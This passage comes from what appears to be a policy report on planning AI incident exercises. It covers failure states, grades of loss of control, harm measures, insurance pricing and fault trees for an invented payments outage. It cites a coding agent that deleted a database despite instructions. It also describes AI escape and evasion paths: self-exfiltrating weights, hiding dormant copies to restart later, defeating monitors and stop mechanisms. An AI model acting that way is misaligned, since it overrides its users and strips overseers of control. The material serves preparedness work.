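This is closer to a usable failure state, because it does not specify how the AI system behaved. But a single death counts as a serious incident, so the term covers events far smaller than a catastrophe. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also notes that the act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised it for this.

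Under the draft guidance, a disruption may be irreversible if someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or if essential records, including financial transactions, are lost and cannot be reliably reconstructed. A week-long outage at a bank may therefore be serious without being irreversible if the systems come back intact, while a one-hour fault that corrupts a month of transactions beyond repair may be both. The Commission expects that providers will not always know which kind of disruption they are facing, and tells them to send an initial report if they are unsure.

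That guidance covers "high-risk" AI systems, a category based on what the system is for, and leaves out incidents involving the general-purpose models that frontier developers make. A voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers those models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers who do not sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

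The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents that developers report. These include self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The act's definition of a serious incident has no such category, and under the code the act's definitions prevail in any conflict. If a model copied itself out without harming anyone, its developer could argue that this was only a near miss, the code's term for a serious incident that could have happened but did not.

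### Grades of lost control

Under these laws, loss of control either has or has not happened. Researchers have tried to grade it, which would let organisers choose how bad to make their failure state.

Gruetzemacher borrows his main distinction from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. He then sorts incidents into three classes by the response they justify. Responders can contain a Class 0 incident without disrupting more than one data centre. A Class 1 incident justifies shutting down cloud regions or cutting networks. A Class 2 incident justifies an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as the power supply, even though this would probably harm billions of people. He accepts that the boundaries between the classes are unclear.

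Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, started from the scenarios that other people had written. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 contained enough detail for the researchers to estimate what the outcome would cost. From these they derived three grades:

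- Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. In one real case, a coding agent deleted a company's database after its users had told it to change nothing.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict, and none was a deviation. Stix and colleagues argue that deviations are too small to be called "loss of control".

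Stix and colleagues set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion in losses. They took a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and adjusted it for inflation. The assessment used that threshold to decide whether a cyberattack on data was a national-level event. For cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, it used $100 million, so an incident's grade could depend on which kind of attack it most resembled.

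A bigger problem is how the paper measures persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. It uses the same estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence. The paper treats this as close enough for its 12 scenarios, but it puts them all on a straight line when severity is plotted against persistence, so the plot can't represent an incident that costs little but is very hard to stop.

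Suppose a payments regulator has to grade an incident one day after it began, without access to the developer's logs. She cannot tell whether regaining control is impossible, because a failed attempt doesn't rule out that another would succeed. She also cannot be sure that regaining control will be extremely costly until somebody has incurred the cost. Gruetzemacher's classes depend on what response the incident deserves, which may differ from the response the regulator sees. If officials had shut down a cloud region, for example, they could have overreacted. To use the grades from Stix and colleagues, she would need an estimate of the total damage, which nobody will have on the first day.

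She might not recognise the end of the incident either. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI system working against its operators could hide dormant copies on ordinary people's devices and restart once the authorities relaxed. Until the restart, the response would look successful from outside. The beginning can be just as unclear. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may be unable to pinpoint when they lost it.

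Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, but suggests that catastrophic cases may often be easier to recognise than smaller ones. This is plausible for an AI system that has taken over a power grid, but it is less helpful near the boundaries between grades, where the regulator would most need to know which response to support.

An organiser would do better to base the failure state on questions that people can answer today, such as whether the developer has ordered its agents to stop, whether they have stopped, and whether it can list every machine they are running on. The answers show what the developer can control now, though not how badly the incident will end.

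### Before or after the point of no return

Organisers also have to decide whether to work back from an irreversible outcome or from the last point at which people could still have recovered.

An irreversible outcome is useful as a failure state because people can't easily dispute that it has happened. The family with a flight to catch, for example, has failed once the plane has left without them. But the irreversible outcomes that people fear most from AI are hard to describe precisely. Stix and colleagues suggest that extinction scenarios are rarer in the literature partly because they contain so many unknowns. Extinction scenarios also can't be used to rehearse what to do afterwards.

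The last recoverable point is closer to the decisions that could help. One candidate is what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, a short phase in which a highly capable AI system has begun to operate independently but has not yet spread or built any backup. The system still depends on identifiable computers and networks, so people have a chance of cutting it off.

Organisers seldom know where the last recoverable point is until they have done the exercise. A family that misses a flight might count back from it and find that it should have checked the passports a month ahead. If the family had begun by assuming that everything was recoverable until the morning of departure, it would have built its mistake into the exercise. An AI incident may also have several last recoverable points. Damaged records could be beyond repair after two hours, while responders might still be able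 to catch the agents on the third day.

It is usually better to choose an outcome that is unacceptable and observable, even if it is partly recoverable, and use the exercise to find the last chance to prevent it. The ECB did something similar when it chose a loss of capital that would weaken a bank without necessarily closing it. Players may treat the failure state as the end of the incident. Organisers can reduce this risk by asking what would become irreversible if nothing changed over the following day.

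### The invented case

The following case is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. A developer's AI agents disrupt a payments network that serves 5 million people. The failure state is:

> The payments network has been down for 24 hours, and the developer's agents still run on outside machines that nobody can list.

"Down" means that none of the 5 million people can pay through the network, and the outage is timed from the last completed payment. Anyone who uses the network can check whether it is down. "Outside machines" are computers that the developer does not run. The wording doesn't specify how the agents got onto them or how they stopped the payments, so the players still have causes to trace.

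The condition that "nobody can list" the machines is hard to test. If an agent turns up on a machine missing from the developer's list, the list is incomplete, but no number of correct entries can prove that it is complete. The organisers therefore need a rule that this part of the failure state holds unless the developer can show how it knows that it has found every machine.

A day without payments sounds like a catastrophe, but under several of the published definitions it might not be one.

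| Definition | Does the invented case meet it? |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm in California and New York | Probably not. Nobody in the case has died or suffered an injury, and $1 billion would be $200 for each user, when many payments are only late. |
| Critical safety incident in California and New York | Only if someone is hurt, or if the agents deceived the developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. |
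| Irreversible disruption under the EU's AI Act | Only if something is beyond repair, such as lost transaction records. |
| Serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code | Yes, if the agents attacked the network or copied the model's weights. |
| Bounded loss of control, as defined by Stix and colleagues | Only if the damage reaches $1.4 billion, or $280 for each user. |
| Extremely costly or impossible to regain control, as defined by Gruetzemacher | Nobody can tell yet. |

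If the damage were $50 per user, the total would be $250 million, and the case would count as a deviation under Stix and colleagues' boundary. But they describe deviations as fairly easy to contain, and here nobody knows where the agents are. The same damage would count as a national-level event under the $100 million threshold for attacks on physical infrastructure.

The failure state combines a payment network outage with agents running on unknown machines because either would be easier to deal with alone. Network operators have plans for ordinary outages. If payments were still working, the agents would be alarming, but the developer would have more time to look for them. When both happen together, restarting the network is dangerous because the agents might take it down again. Gruetzemacher similarly warns that lifting containment before dealing with the AI system would bring back the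 original problem. At the 24th hour, the operator may be able to restart the network within minutes without knowing whether it will stay up.

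## Measures of harm that can replace money

Because a bank counts its losses in money, it can add together very different kinds of loss. Supervisors can then set a single limit, such as the three-percentage-point fall in the capital ratio that the ECB uses, and compare the cost of a war with that of a cyberattack. A board can also check whether a safeguard costs more than it saves.

The harms from AI incidents have no common unit, but organisers can measure each kind separately. Regulators and safety agencies already use several such measures, each with a different flaw.

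### People killed or injured

Few people would dispute that deaths should count as a measure of harm. The Californian and New York laws on frontier models set their threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Because the laws count a death and a serious injury equally, an incident that seriously injured 51 people would exceed the threshold even if nobody died, but one that killed 50 people and injured no one else would not.

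The count also comes late. If a hospital loses its records, a patient whose scan is postponed may die of cancer two years later. Statisticians might find that 40 more people died than usual without being able to say which deaths the outage caused. The count may still be zero on the day of the incident, when someone has to decide whether to shut down a data centre.

Health economists can combine deaths and injuries by counting the years of healthy life that people lose. This method counts a death at 30 as a greater loss than a death at 85, which many people would dispute. It also leaves out the harm to someone who is healthy but can't buy food.

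### Time without a service

British financial regulators measure disruption mainly by how long it lasts. A bank must set an impact tolerance, the most disruption it can accept, for each of its important services. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Impact tolerances* requires every tolerance to include a length of time or a deadline, such as 24 hours or the end of the day. A bank can add a volume, for example by requiring that a service not run below 60% of its normal capacity for more than six hours.

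To find the limit, a bank can suppose that a service has been down for one day and ask whether this would endanger the bank or, if the bank is important enough, the UK's financial stability. If not, it tries two days, then three. It must assume that the disruption has already happened and ignore its cause and likelihood. The limit must also hold at the busiest times, so a bank can't base it on a quiet Sunday if its customers receive their wages on a Friday.

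The regulators want firms to consider their customers as well as themselves. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Building operational resilience* sets a tolerance at the first point where disruption would cause "intolerable levels of harm to consumers" or put market integrity at risk. The Investment Association's *Scenario Testing* (2021), guidance from a trade body for fund managers, describes this as a change from earlier tests, some of which focused on harm to the firm and the market.

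The length of an outage doesn't capture everything that makes it intolerable. The Financial Conduct Authority's *SYSC 15A.2 Operational resilience requirements* tells firms to consider how many clients would suffer, how vulnerable they are, how much money they could lose, and what would happen if several services failed together. For example, a one-day outage could affect a bank serving hedge funds very differently from one serving pensioners who withdraw cash every Monday. Firms have found it hard to balance the time limit against other measures, according to The Investment Association (2021).

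The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has also set a tolerance for the financial system as a whole. The system should be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in a severe but plausible crisis. As of March 2024 the committee had set no such limit for other services but was considering whether to, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024).

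A 2022 exercise exposed a weakness in the payments limit. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes the scenario, in which an attacker helped by an insider changed the payee details at two firms at once to redirect retail payments. A bank that rushed to restart before midnight might have met its deadline but sent its customers' money to the attacker. The committee had already accepted that recovering on time could sometimes do more harm than recovering late. After the test, it changed the limit to allow for this, and for cases in which a firm cannot restart until a supplier has recovered.

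The same problem would arise in the invented case, where restarting the network could give the agents another chance to take it down. A time limit is useful for defining when an outage has become unacceptable, but meeting that limit is a bad reason to restore service before it's safe.

The harm from a payments outage depends on how well people cope as well as how long it lasts. Breeden and Mackinnon suggest that banks could hand out emergency cash or extend overdrafts while payments are down. Either would reduce the harm without shortening the outage.

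Even specialists struggle with the payments limit. Firms in the Bank's 2024 test could model the scenario well but did not fully understand the tolerance or how a disruption might lead to financial instability, according to FIN.'s *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*. A Bank official quoted in PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience* wanted payment systems to consult their users and the wider market more when setting their limits. An AI developer that chose a limit quickly and without consulting anyone would probably do worse.

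The Bank's 2026 test looks beyond payments to the failure of a cloud provider, and the Bank plans to publish the findings in summer 2027, according to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. According to UK Finance (2026), a banking trade body, the committee found in July that advances in frontier AI since December 2025 had increased the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational weaknesses.

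### People, systems and countries affected

Organisers can also count the people or things an incident affects. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major technology incidents, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds for a major incident. The table applies the main thresholds to the invented case, assuming the network's operator is a firm covered by the act.

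| Criterion | Limit | The invented case after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | More than 10% of the service's users, or more than 100,000 | Exceeded: all 5 million |
| Time | An incident of more than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime in a critical service | Exceeded after 2 hours |
| Countries | An impact in at least two EU member states | Not specified |
| Cost to the firm | More than €100,000 | Almost certainly exceeded, at 2 cents per user |
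| Data | A loss that damages the firm's business or its ability to follow the rules, or an intrusion that could lead to data losses | Depends on how the agents stopped the payments |
| Reputation | Any of four signs, including coverage in the media | Exceeded |

An incident counts as major if it affects critical services and either exceeds any two of these limits or involves a malicious intrusion that could lead to data losses. The invented case would therefore become a major incident after about two hours, long before the failure state. The limits are low because they are meant to make firms report incidents, so an organiser who wants to define a catastrophe should use the same criteria with higher limits.

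The limit of 100,000 clients covers incidents at large firms that fall below the 10% limit. At a firm with 5 million clients, 10% is 500,000 people, so if the percentage were the only limit, the firm could leave 400,000 people without a service and not exceed it.

The number of clients affected can mislead because a client may be a person or a company. A firm that can't pay its 10,000 staff counts the same as a student who can't buy lunch. The regulation partly corrects for this, because one client can be enough to meet the criterion if its difficulties would seriously affect the financial firm's own business or the market. The number of countries affected is an even weaker guide to harm. A fault that affects a few customers in Belgium and a few in Luxembourg meets the test, while an outage across all of Germany might not. The Commission included this criterion to capture effects across borders,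 and relies on the others for harm within one country.

Counting systems is harder still when an AI agent can copy itself. Firms that cannot count the affected clients may estimate the number from a comparable period, which works for payments because their volume is similar from week to week. A developer whose agents have escaped for the first time has no earlier escape to use for comparison. In the invented case, the developer's lack of a reliable count is part of the failure.

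### Whether the harm can be undone

Harm can be measured by whether it can be put right, or by the time and work needed to do so. A late wage payment can still be made, but a destroyed record may be gone for good. Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025), written for firms in the London insurance market, uses this measure to grade disruptions. An inconvenience is short and costs the customer nothing, and the firm has put it right. In the next grade, harm, customers may lose money, but the firm can compensate them, and even a long disruption has been or can be resolved. Effects such as distress and damage to a firm's soundness rank above harm.

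The EU's AI Act includes a similar test, based on whether a disruption to critical infrastructure is irreversible. Time limits don't account for irreversibility, which matters because responders should take more care over harm they can't repair later.

Reversibility does not measure the size of a harm. The loss of one family's wedding photographs is irreversible, while people usually consider a recession that puts a million people out of work for a year recoverable. Whether a harm is reversible also depends on who suffers it. A bank can correct a missed rent payment within minutes of restarting its systems, but the customer may already have lost the flat.

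### Severity scales

Some agencies rate different kinds of harm on a single scale. The International Nuclear Event Scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Officials separately rate an event's effects on people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and the failure of safety measures, then use the highest rating. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is rated level 5 because the reactor core was badly damaged, although little radiation escaped.

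This is appealing for AI because a scale based only on casualties would rate an incident at zero if a model escaped from several layers of security but happened to hurt nobody.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses six categories for cyber incidents. The most serious, a national cyber emergency, is an incident that causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, and that leads to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life. Anyone applying this definition has to judge whether a day without payments is "sustained" disruption and whether its consequences are "severe".

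Scales like these are useful for telling ministers and the public how bad things are, but they are poorly suited to arithmetic. A planner can't work out how many incidents in the UK's second category would be as bad as one national emergency, because nobody has defined how much worse a national emergency is. The nuclear scale does roughly define the differences between its levels, but it stops at 7, so Chernobyl and Fukushima share a level even though Chernobyl released several times as much radiation. Ratings can also take time. Japan did not raise Fukushima to level 7 until a month after the accident began.

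There is not yet an established scale of this kind for AI incidents. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard way to describe AI security incidents. Its definition lists injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment, but it does not rank them, and the paper leaves severity scores to later work. The European standards body ETSI has adopted the scheme as the basis for a reporting standard, so agencies may soon collect many comparable descriptions of AI incidents without being able to say which were worse.

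### Why person-hours do not add up

Multiplying the number of people affected by the length of an outage can give the same total for harms that few people would call equal. If 5 million people go without payments for 24 hours, the total is 120 million person-hours. It is the same if 500,000 people go without hospital records for 10 days, or 240 hours.

One reason is that a person-hour counts the tenth day of an outage the same as the first. For many services the harm speeds up, as people run out of cash, medicine or patience. Suppose the harm to each person grows with the number of hours raised to a power p, so that the total for N people over h hours is N × hᵖ. The hospital outage affects a tenth as many people for ten times as long, so its harm relative to the payments outage is

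0.1 × 10ᵖ = 10ᵖ⁻¹.

People who count person-hours assume that p is 1, usually without noticing, which makes the two equal. If p is 2, the hospital outage is ten times worse. If p is 0.5, because people find ways to cope after the first few hours, the hospital outage is about a third as bad.

The services also differ in how many people need them. Suppose only 4% of the 500,000 people need hospital care during the ten days. That is 20,000 people, or 4.8 million person-hours. If nearly everyone in the payments outage needs to buy something, that outage now looks 25 times worse than the hospital one. This count is more accurate, but the result is harder to believe, because one of those 20,000 patients may receive a drug she is allergic to.

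A planner could correct for this by giving an hour without hospital care a larger weight than an hour without payments. A weight 25 times as large would make the two outages equal. Most people would want it to be higher, but they would disagree about how much higher. A bank's test hides this disagreement by measuring harm in money. Person-hours are still useful for comparing similar outages of the same service, such as two ways of restarting a payments network.

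### Several limits instead of one total

Organisers can avoid choosing weights for different harms by setting a separate limit for each and treating a breach of any one as a failure. They might set one limit for deaths, one for hours of payment outage and one for lost records. Doctors can then advise on the limit for deaths and payments engineers on the limit for outages, without either having to decide how many hours of outage equal a death.

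Separate limits also suit the mathematics of reverse stress testing. In the simple model used for banks, the most plausible failure lies at a squared distance of ℓ²/(aᵀΣa) from today's conditions, where a lists the harm caused by each shock, ℓ is the limit and Σ describes how the shocks vary together. Because this distance has no unit, a planner can calculate it separately for hours and for records, then compare the two to see which limit is easier to reach.

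Suppose the two shocks are an increase in harmful actions by agents and an increase in how many of those actions the monitoring misses. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. One unit of the first shock adds 8 hours of payment outage and one unit of the second adds 4, with a limit of 24 hours. The squared distance to that limit is 24²/112, or 5.14. One unit of the first shock also destroys 1,000 records and one unit of the second destroys 3,000, with a limit of 9,000. With records counted in thousands, the squared distance is 9²/13, or 6.23. The most likely way to lose 9,000 records is therefore about 58% as plausible as the most likely way to lose payments for 24 hours.

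These inputs are made up, but the example shows that the method can do without a single total, though not without reliable probabilities.

Separate limits can show responders that two outcomes are both bad, but not which one to risk. Suppose the network has been down for 20 hours. The operator can restart now, with a 10% chance of destroying the transaction records, or spend 10 more hours checking them and exceed the 24-hour limit. The organisers could rank the limits, with lives first, then records, then time. But an operator who followed that ranking strictly would have to accept a month without payments to avoid a tiny risk to the records.

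Separate limits for each harm can also produce odd results. With limits of 24 hours and 50 deaths, an outage of 25 hours that hurts nobody is a failure, while one of 23 hours that kills 49 people is not. An organiser could soften this by following DORA's rule that two criteria together make an incident major, and adding lower limits that count only in combination, such as 12 hours and 10 deaths. But each combination requires a judgement about how much of one harm is as bad as another, so an organiser who adds enough of them is weighting the harms again.

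Separate limits for each kind of harm are still the better way to define failure, because people can often agree that 50 deaths and a week without payments are both unacceptable even if they could never agree on how many hours of outage equal one life.

### Harms with no clear start

All these limits work best for a harm that begins at a known time. DORA's clock normally starts when the incident occurs, or when somebody notices it if the firm can't tell when it occurred. If the firm later learns that the incident began earlier, the start moves back to the first trace in its logs. This works for an intruder who has been in a system for a month, but not for a population that has gradually come to rely on chatbots for company, because there may be no first trace.

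Repeated small harms are easier to handle. A British impact tolerance covers a single disruption, so a service with a 24-hour limit could be down for 20 hours every week without exceeding it. DORA requires firms to check each month for recurring incidents. If at least two happen within six months, appear to share a root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident, they count as one. For example, two 90-minute failures of a critical service would total three hours of downtime, over DORA's two-hour limit.

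An AI exercise could use the same idea. If a developer's agents corrupt a few hundred records each week, the organisers can set a limit on the total over six months. Deciding which incidents have the same cause is difficult, because a developer could describe ten similar errors by its agents as ten unrelated bugs.

Psychological harm is harder to count. The Lloyd's ladder mentions distress, but complaints are a poor measure of it, because some distressed people don't complain and others complain about outages that hardly affected them. Organisers could compare calls to crisis helplines, or answers to a regular survey, with those from before the incident. This only works if someone collected the earlier figures, and a difference could have other causes, such as a recession in the same month.

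Organisers can use a slow harm as a failure state if they give it a date and a comparison. "People trust banks less" is too vague, but "one year after the outage, a quarter of users still keep their wages in cash" would do. Participants can count back from that date, though the last useful chance to act may be a period of months rather than a single moment. A one-afternoon rehearsal is probably a poor way to study such a harm. It is more useful to ask whether a slow change could make a sudden failure worse. For instance, a payments company that has used agents for three years may have nobody left who knows how to run the network without them.

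### The case for pricing after all

The best reason to try to price the harm is that somebody eventually has to choose between buying better monitoring and buying a standby payments system, and separate limits don't help much with that choice. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes pricing harm by combining scenario writing with insurance.

These exercises are modelled on one that the US government runs for terrorism insurance. In its 2024 data request, the government asked insurers how much they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium through central Atlanta. No such attack has happened, so the insurers had no past claims to consult. The government gave them the street corner, time, amount of explosive and wind direction, and they had to work out which of their policies would pay.

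For AI, an agency such as a government body, a charity or an insurer would describe an imagined catastrophe in similar detail. A separate group of underwriters, who decide what an insurer should charge for a risk, would then estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost. The agency would combine these estimates with those for events that have happened, publish the result and write another scenario.

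In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss from an event is λ × ξ, where λ is the expected number of events a year and ξ is the average loss per event. Suppose underwriters estimated that the invented case would happen once in 100 years and cost $250 million, or $50 per user. The expected loss would be $2.5 million a year. If a standby payments system would reduce the cost to $50 million, the expected loss would fall to $0.5 million a year. On these figures, the system would be worth up to $2 million a year.

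Estimates of this kind would fit well into a backward-working exercise. Carpenter and colleagues want scenarios to include points where somebody could have acted differently, so that underwriters can price the event with and without that action. The fourth step of the exercise, ordering the response, requires the same kind of points.

Separating writers from underwriters is the most attractive part of the proposal. A good writer can make an unlikely disaster feel close, but a sceptical underwriter can still give it a very low probability. This only helps if the underwriters are sceptical. If they find the story as frightening as the writers do, the process produces an exaggerated number that looks more reliable because it came from an insurer. Carpenter and colleagues discuss this danger, including the possibility that one inflated estimate could lead a regulator to delay a useful technology.

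They also prove that an analyst who ignores imagined events will underestimate the expected loss. If she counts only a fraction π of an imagined risk, she misses (1 − π) × λ × ξ. With π at 0.2, she would miss $2 million of the $2.5 million in the example. But the proof measures her error against the underwriters' estimate, since nobody knows the true loss. If that estimate is ten times too high, most of the $2 million comes from the underwriters' mistake. The basic model allows for mistakes in the estimated losses but assumes that they average out to zero, which is hard to check for events that have never happened.

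To keep the mathematics manageable, the model also assumes that a catastrophe today doesn't change the chance of another tomorrow. Carpenter and colleagues suggest this may suit a scheming AI system that avoids giving any warning. They accept that it fits attacks less well, since one new exploit can lead to a series of them, and that damage can spread from power grids to transport and then to banks. The model also leaves out risks that change slowly, so it doesn't help with harms that have no clear start.

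The average loss must also be finite, and for some risks it is not. Suppose the smallest catastrophe costs $1 billion, and each time the size of the loss grows tenfold, the chance of exceeding it falls tenfold. Losses between $1 billion and $10 billion then add $2.3 billion to the average. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion add the same amount, as does every further tenfold step. The average therefore depends on the largest loss the underwriter counts, and for AI some people would count losses up to human extinction.

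The model is also risk-neutral, which means it counts a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $1 million. A government that could easily absorb a $1 million loss might pay far more than that to avoid the chance of losing $1 trillion.

A critic could also object that the American precedent covers only the easier half of the job, because insurers are mainly asked how much they would lose in the attack, not how likely it is. Their answers also leave out some of the harm. For injured workers, the instructions let insurers count only medical expenses. Insurers also have no reason to report losses that no policy covers, so the harm to someone who can't buy food for a day may never be counted.

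Market prices might not be much better. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can make firms safer by inspecting them, funding safety research and charging more for dangerous behaviour. He works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research. He also cites contrary evidence, including insurers that charged too little to win customers and encouraged superficial compliance. Standard policies usually exclude the catastrophes that matter here. Trout thinks a specialised insurer could cover them, preferably one owned by the developers it insures, but he expects this would happen only if governments required the insurance.

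Carpenter and colleagues warn that an AI system working against people might read the published scenarios and choose a harm that nobody had imagined, a problem bank supervisors don't have. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, though this would make it harder for others to check the estimates or learn from them.

For these reasons, a price is a poor way to decide whether an AI incident counts as a catastrophe. It is more useful for comparing responses to the same incident, because many of the errors affect both sides. If the standby system in the example is worth buying whether the incident costs $150 million or $1 billion, the board doesn't need the exact figure. Underwriters should give a range, and the organisers should list the harms it leaves out.

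### Limits for the invented case

The invented case already has a failure state, but players could avoid it without preventing serious harm. The network counts as down only while none of its 5 million users can pay, so reconnecting a single town would count as ending the outage. The operator could also restart the network in time by destroying the records. Extra limits rule out these solutions because breaching any one of them counts as failure, even if players avoid the original failure state.

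All the limits below are invented. The limit for deaths and injuries is lower than in the American state laws because responders could probably trace only some of the casualties to the outage. Distress has no limit because nobody could measure it reliably within a day, but the organisers would still record it.

| Measure | Limit | Position after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Outage and control (the failure state) | 24 hours without payments, with agents on outside machines that nobody can list | Reached |
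| People unable to pay | More than 500,000 people for 72 hours, even if the agents have stopped | 5 million people for 24 hours |
| Deaths and serious injuries | 10 people | None known |
| Other services | A second essential service stops, in any country | Not reached |
| Reversibility | More than 1% of one day's payment records lost for good | Unknown until the operator has checked |
| Repeated outages | 48 hours in total within six months, from the same cause | 24 hours |
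| Distress | No limit; compare calls to debt and crisis helplines with the same week last year | Too early to tell |

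## Tracing the failure back to its causes

Players trace a failure state back to its causes by asking what must have been true just before it. Limiting the question to the moment just before keeps them from jumping to a favourite culprit, such as hackers. In the invented case, a minute before the 24th hour, no payment has gone through since the previous day, the agents are still running, and nobody knows where they are running. These answers are less dramatic than naming a culprit, but they leave more possible causes open.

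### The backward step

Players repeat the question for each answer. They join causes with "and" if the event requires all of them, and with "or" if any one is enough. For example, a family will miss its flight if a passport has expired or if everyone reaches the airport too late. But a cancelled train makes them late only if they also fail to find a taxi.

To tell the two apart, players can imagine removing one cause. If the event can still happen another way, that cause belongs with "or"; otherwise, it belongs with "and".

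The players trace the failure back until they reach something that a person could have changed. Stopping at "the AI misbehaved" would be too early, because it gives nobody anything to do. In the invented case, the agents may have strayed because one of them had access to a system it did not need. The players can stop there, since an administrator can remove that access. They could go on to say that the developer was in a hurry because its competitors were. That may be true, but players who work for the developer can't do much about it. A regulator running the same exercise might continue, because it can set rules for all the competitors.

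Engineers also have methods that start from the parts of a system. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from safety-critical industries, describes one called failure modes and effects analysis. People divide a system into its elements and brainstorm how each could fail, why, and with what effect. They can also give each failure a priority number. This checks single parts thoroughly, but a fault that is harmless by itself may get a low number even if it would cause a disaster in combination with other faults.

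### Fault trees and cut sets

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree in the early 1960s to study how the Minuteman missile's launch system could fail. They put the failure at the top of the diagram and worked down through its causes, joined by "and" or "or", until they reached basic events that they chose not to split further.

The invented case needs three things to go wrong. The developer's agents act outside the systems they are authorised to use (A), nobody reacts in time (B), and an automatic stop mechanism fails (C). As a tree, it looks like this:

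- The failure state occurs if all of these happen:
  - A: agents act outside authorised systems
  - B: nobody reacts in time, because either
    - the monitoring raises no alert, or
    - staff ignore an alert
  - C: the stop mechanism fails

For simplicity, the tree leaves out the payments network's own defences and assumes that agents that get past these safeguards will always take the network down for a day. If the operator could run payments on a standby system, the failure of that system would be a fourth branch.

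A cut set is a group of basic events that together are enough to cause the failure. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. The invented case has two minimal cut sets. In the first, agents act outside authorised systems, the monitoring raises no alert and the stop mechanism fails. The second is the same except that the monitoring raises an alert and staff ignore it. Either set would still be a cut set with a power outage at the developer's head office added, but it would no longer be minimal.

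To prevent the failure, planners have to break every minimal cut set by preventing at least one of its events. In the invented case, a stop mechanism that never failed would break both sets. Monitoring that never missed anything would break only one, because staff could still ignore the alert. Sets with few events deserve the most attention. A set with only one event is a single point of failure, because no other safeguard can prevent the failure once that event happens.

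Each minimal cut set also outlines a scenario that players could rehearse, though there may be far too many to rehearse. If a failure needs three things to go wrong and each has ten possible causes, there are 1,000 combinations, so engineers usually use software to list them and concentrate on the shortest or most likely ones.

### Putting numbers on the tree

These probabilities are invented too. Suppose agents have a 0.1 chance of acting outside authorised systems in a given year. When they do, the monitoring has a 0.2 chance of raising no alert. If it raises one, staff have a 0.1 chance of ignoring it. The stop mechanism has a 0.1 chance of failing when needed.

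Staff can ignore an alert only if there is one, which happens 80% of the time. The chance that nobody reacts in time is therefore

B = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

If the three branches are independent, the chance of the failure is

A × B × C = 0.1 × 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.0028,

or about 1 in 360 each year.

This calculation relies on the stop mechanism working by itself, and on staff having another way to cut the agents off if it doesn't. Suppose instead that the only way to stop the agents is for a member of staff to press a button. The button is no use if nobody reacts, and reacting is no use if the button fails. The failure then needs A and either B or C, and its chance is

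0.1 × (1 − 0.72 × 0.9) = 0.0352.

This is more than 12 times as high, although every safeguard is as reliable as before. An organiser who drew the tree without asking an engineer how the stop mechanism works could easily make this mistake.

### Shared causes

Multiplying the three probabilities also assumes that a failure of monitoring makes a failure of the stop mechanism no more likely. But both might depend on the same record of what the agents are doing. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that a fault disables both when they are needed. If this happens, nothing on the tree can prevent the failure once the agents act outside authorised systems. Otherwise the chances are as before. The total is

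0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.28 × 0.1) = 0.00766,

or about 0.0077. A fault that is absent 95% of the time has made the failure 2.7 times as likely, because it creates a new minimal cut set with only two events.

| Minimal cut set in the invented case | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act outside authorised systems; shared fault | 0.0050 | 65% |
| Agents act outside authorised systems; no alert; stop mechanism fails | 0.0019 | 25% |
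| Agents act outside authorised systems; alert ignored; stop mechanism fails | 0.0008 | 10% |

The lower two rows count only cases without the shared fault.

A developer that did not know about the shared fault could spend its money badly. Halving the chance of a missed alert would reduce the risk by 11%, from 0.0077 to 0.0068, but the developer would expect a reduction of about a third, from 0.0028 to 0.0019. Halving the chance of the shared fault would bring the total down to 0.0052. Even if the stop mechanism never failed for any other reason, the shared fault would leave a risk of 0.005, higher than the developer's original estimate for the whole tree.

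To find shared causes, players can take each pair of branches joined by "and" and ask what both depend on. The shared cause might be a cloud account, a software update, or an engineer who is on call for both. In 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at the Fukushima plant. A developer that uses an AI model to monitor copies of the same model should ask whether all the copies would overlook the same things.

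A single attack of the kind Nagaraj and Lee describe can cause even more of the failures in the tree. In the hypothetical case, an attack that misdirected the agents, hid the evidence and disabled the stop mechanism would be a minimal cut set by itself.

### Why the probabilities are only illustrative

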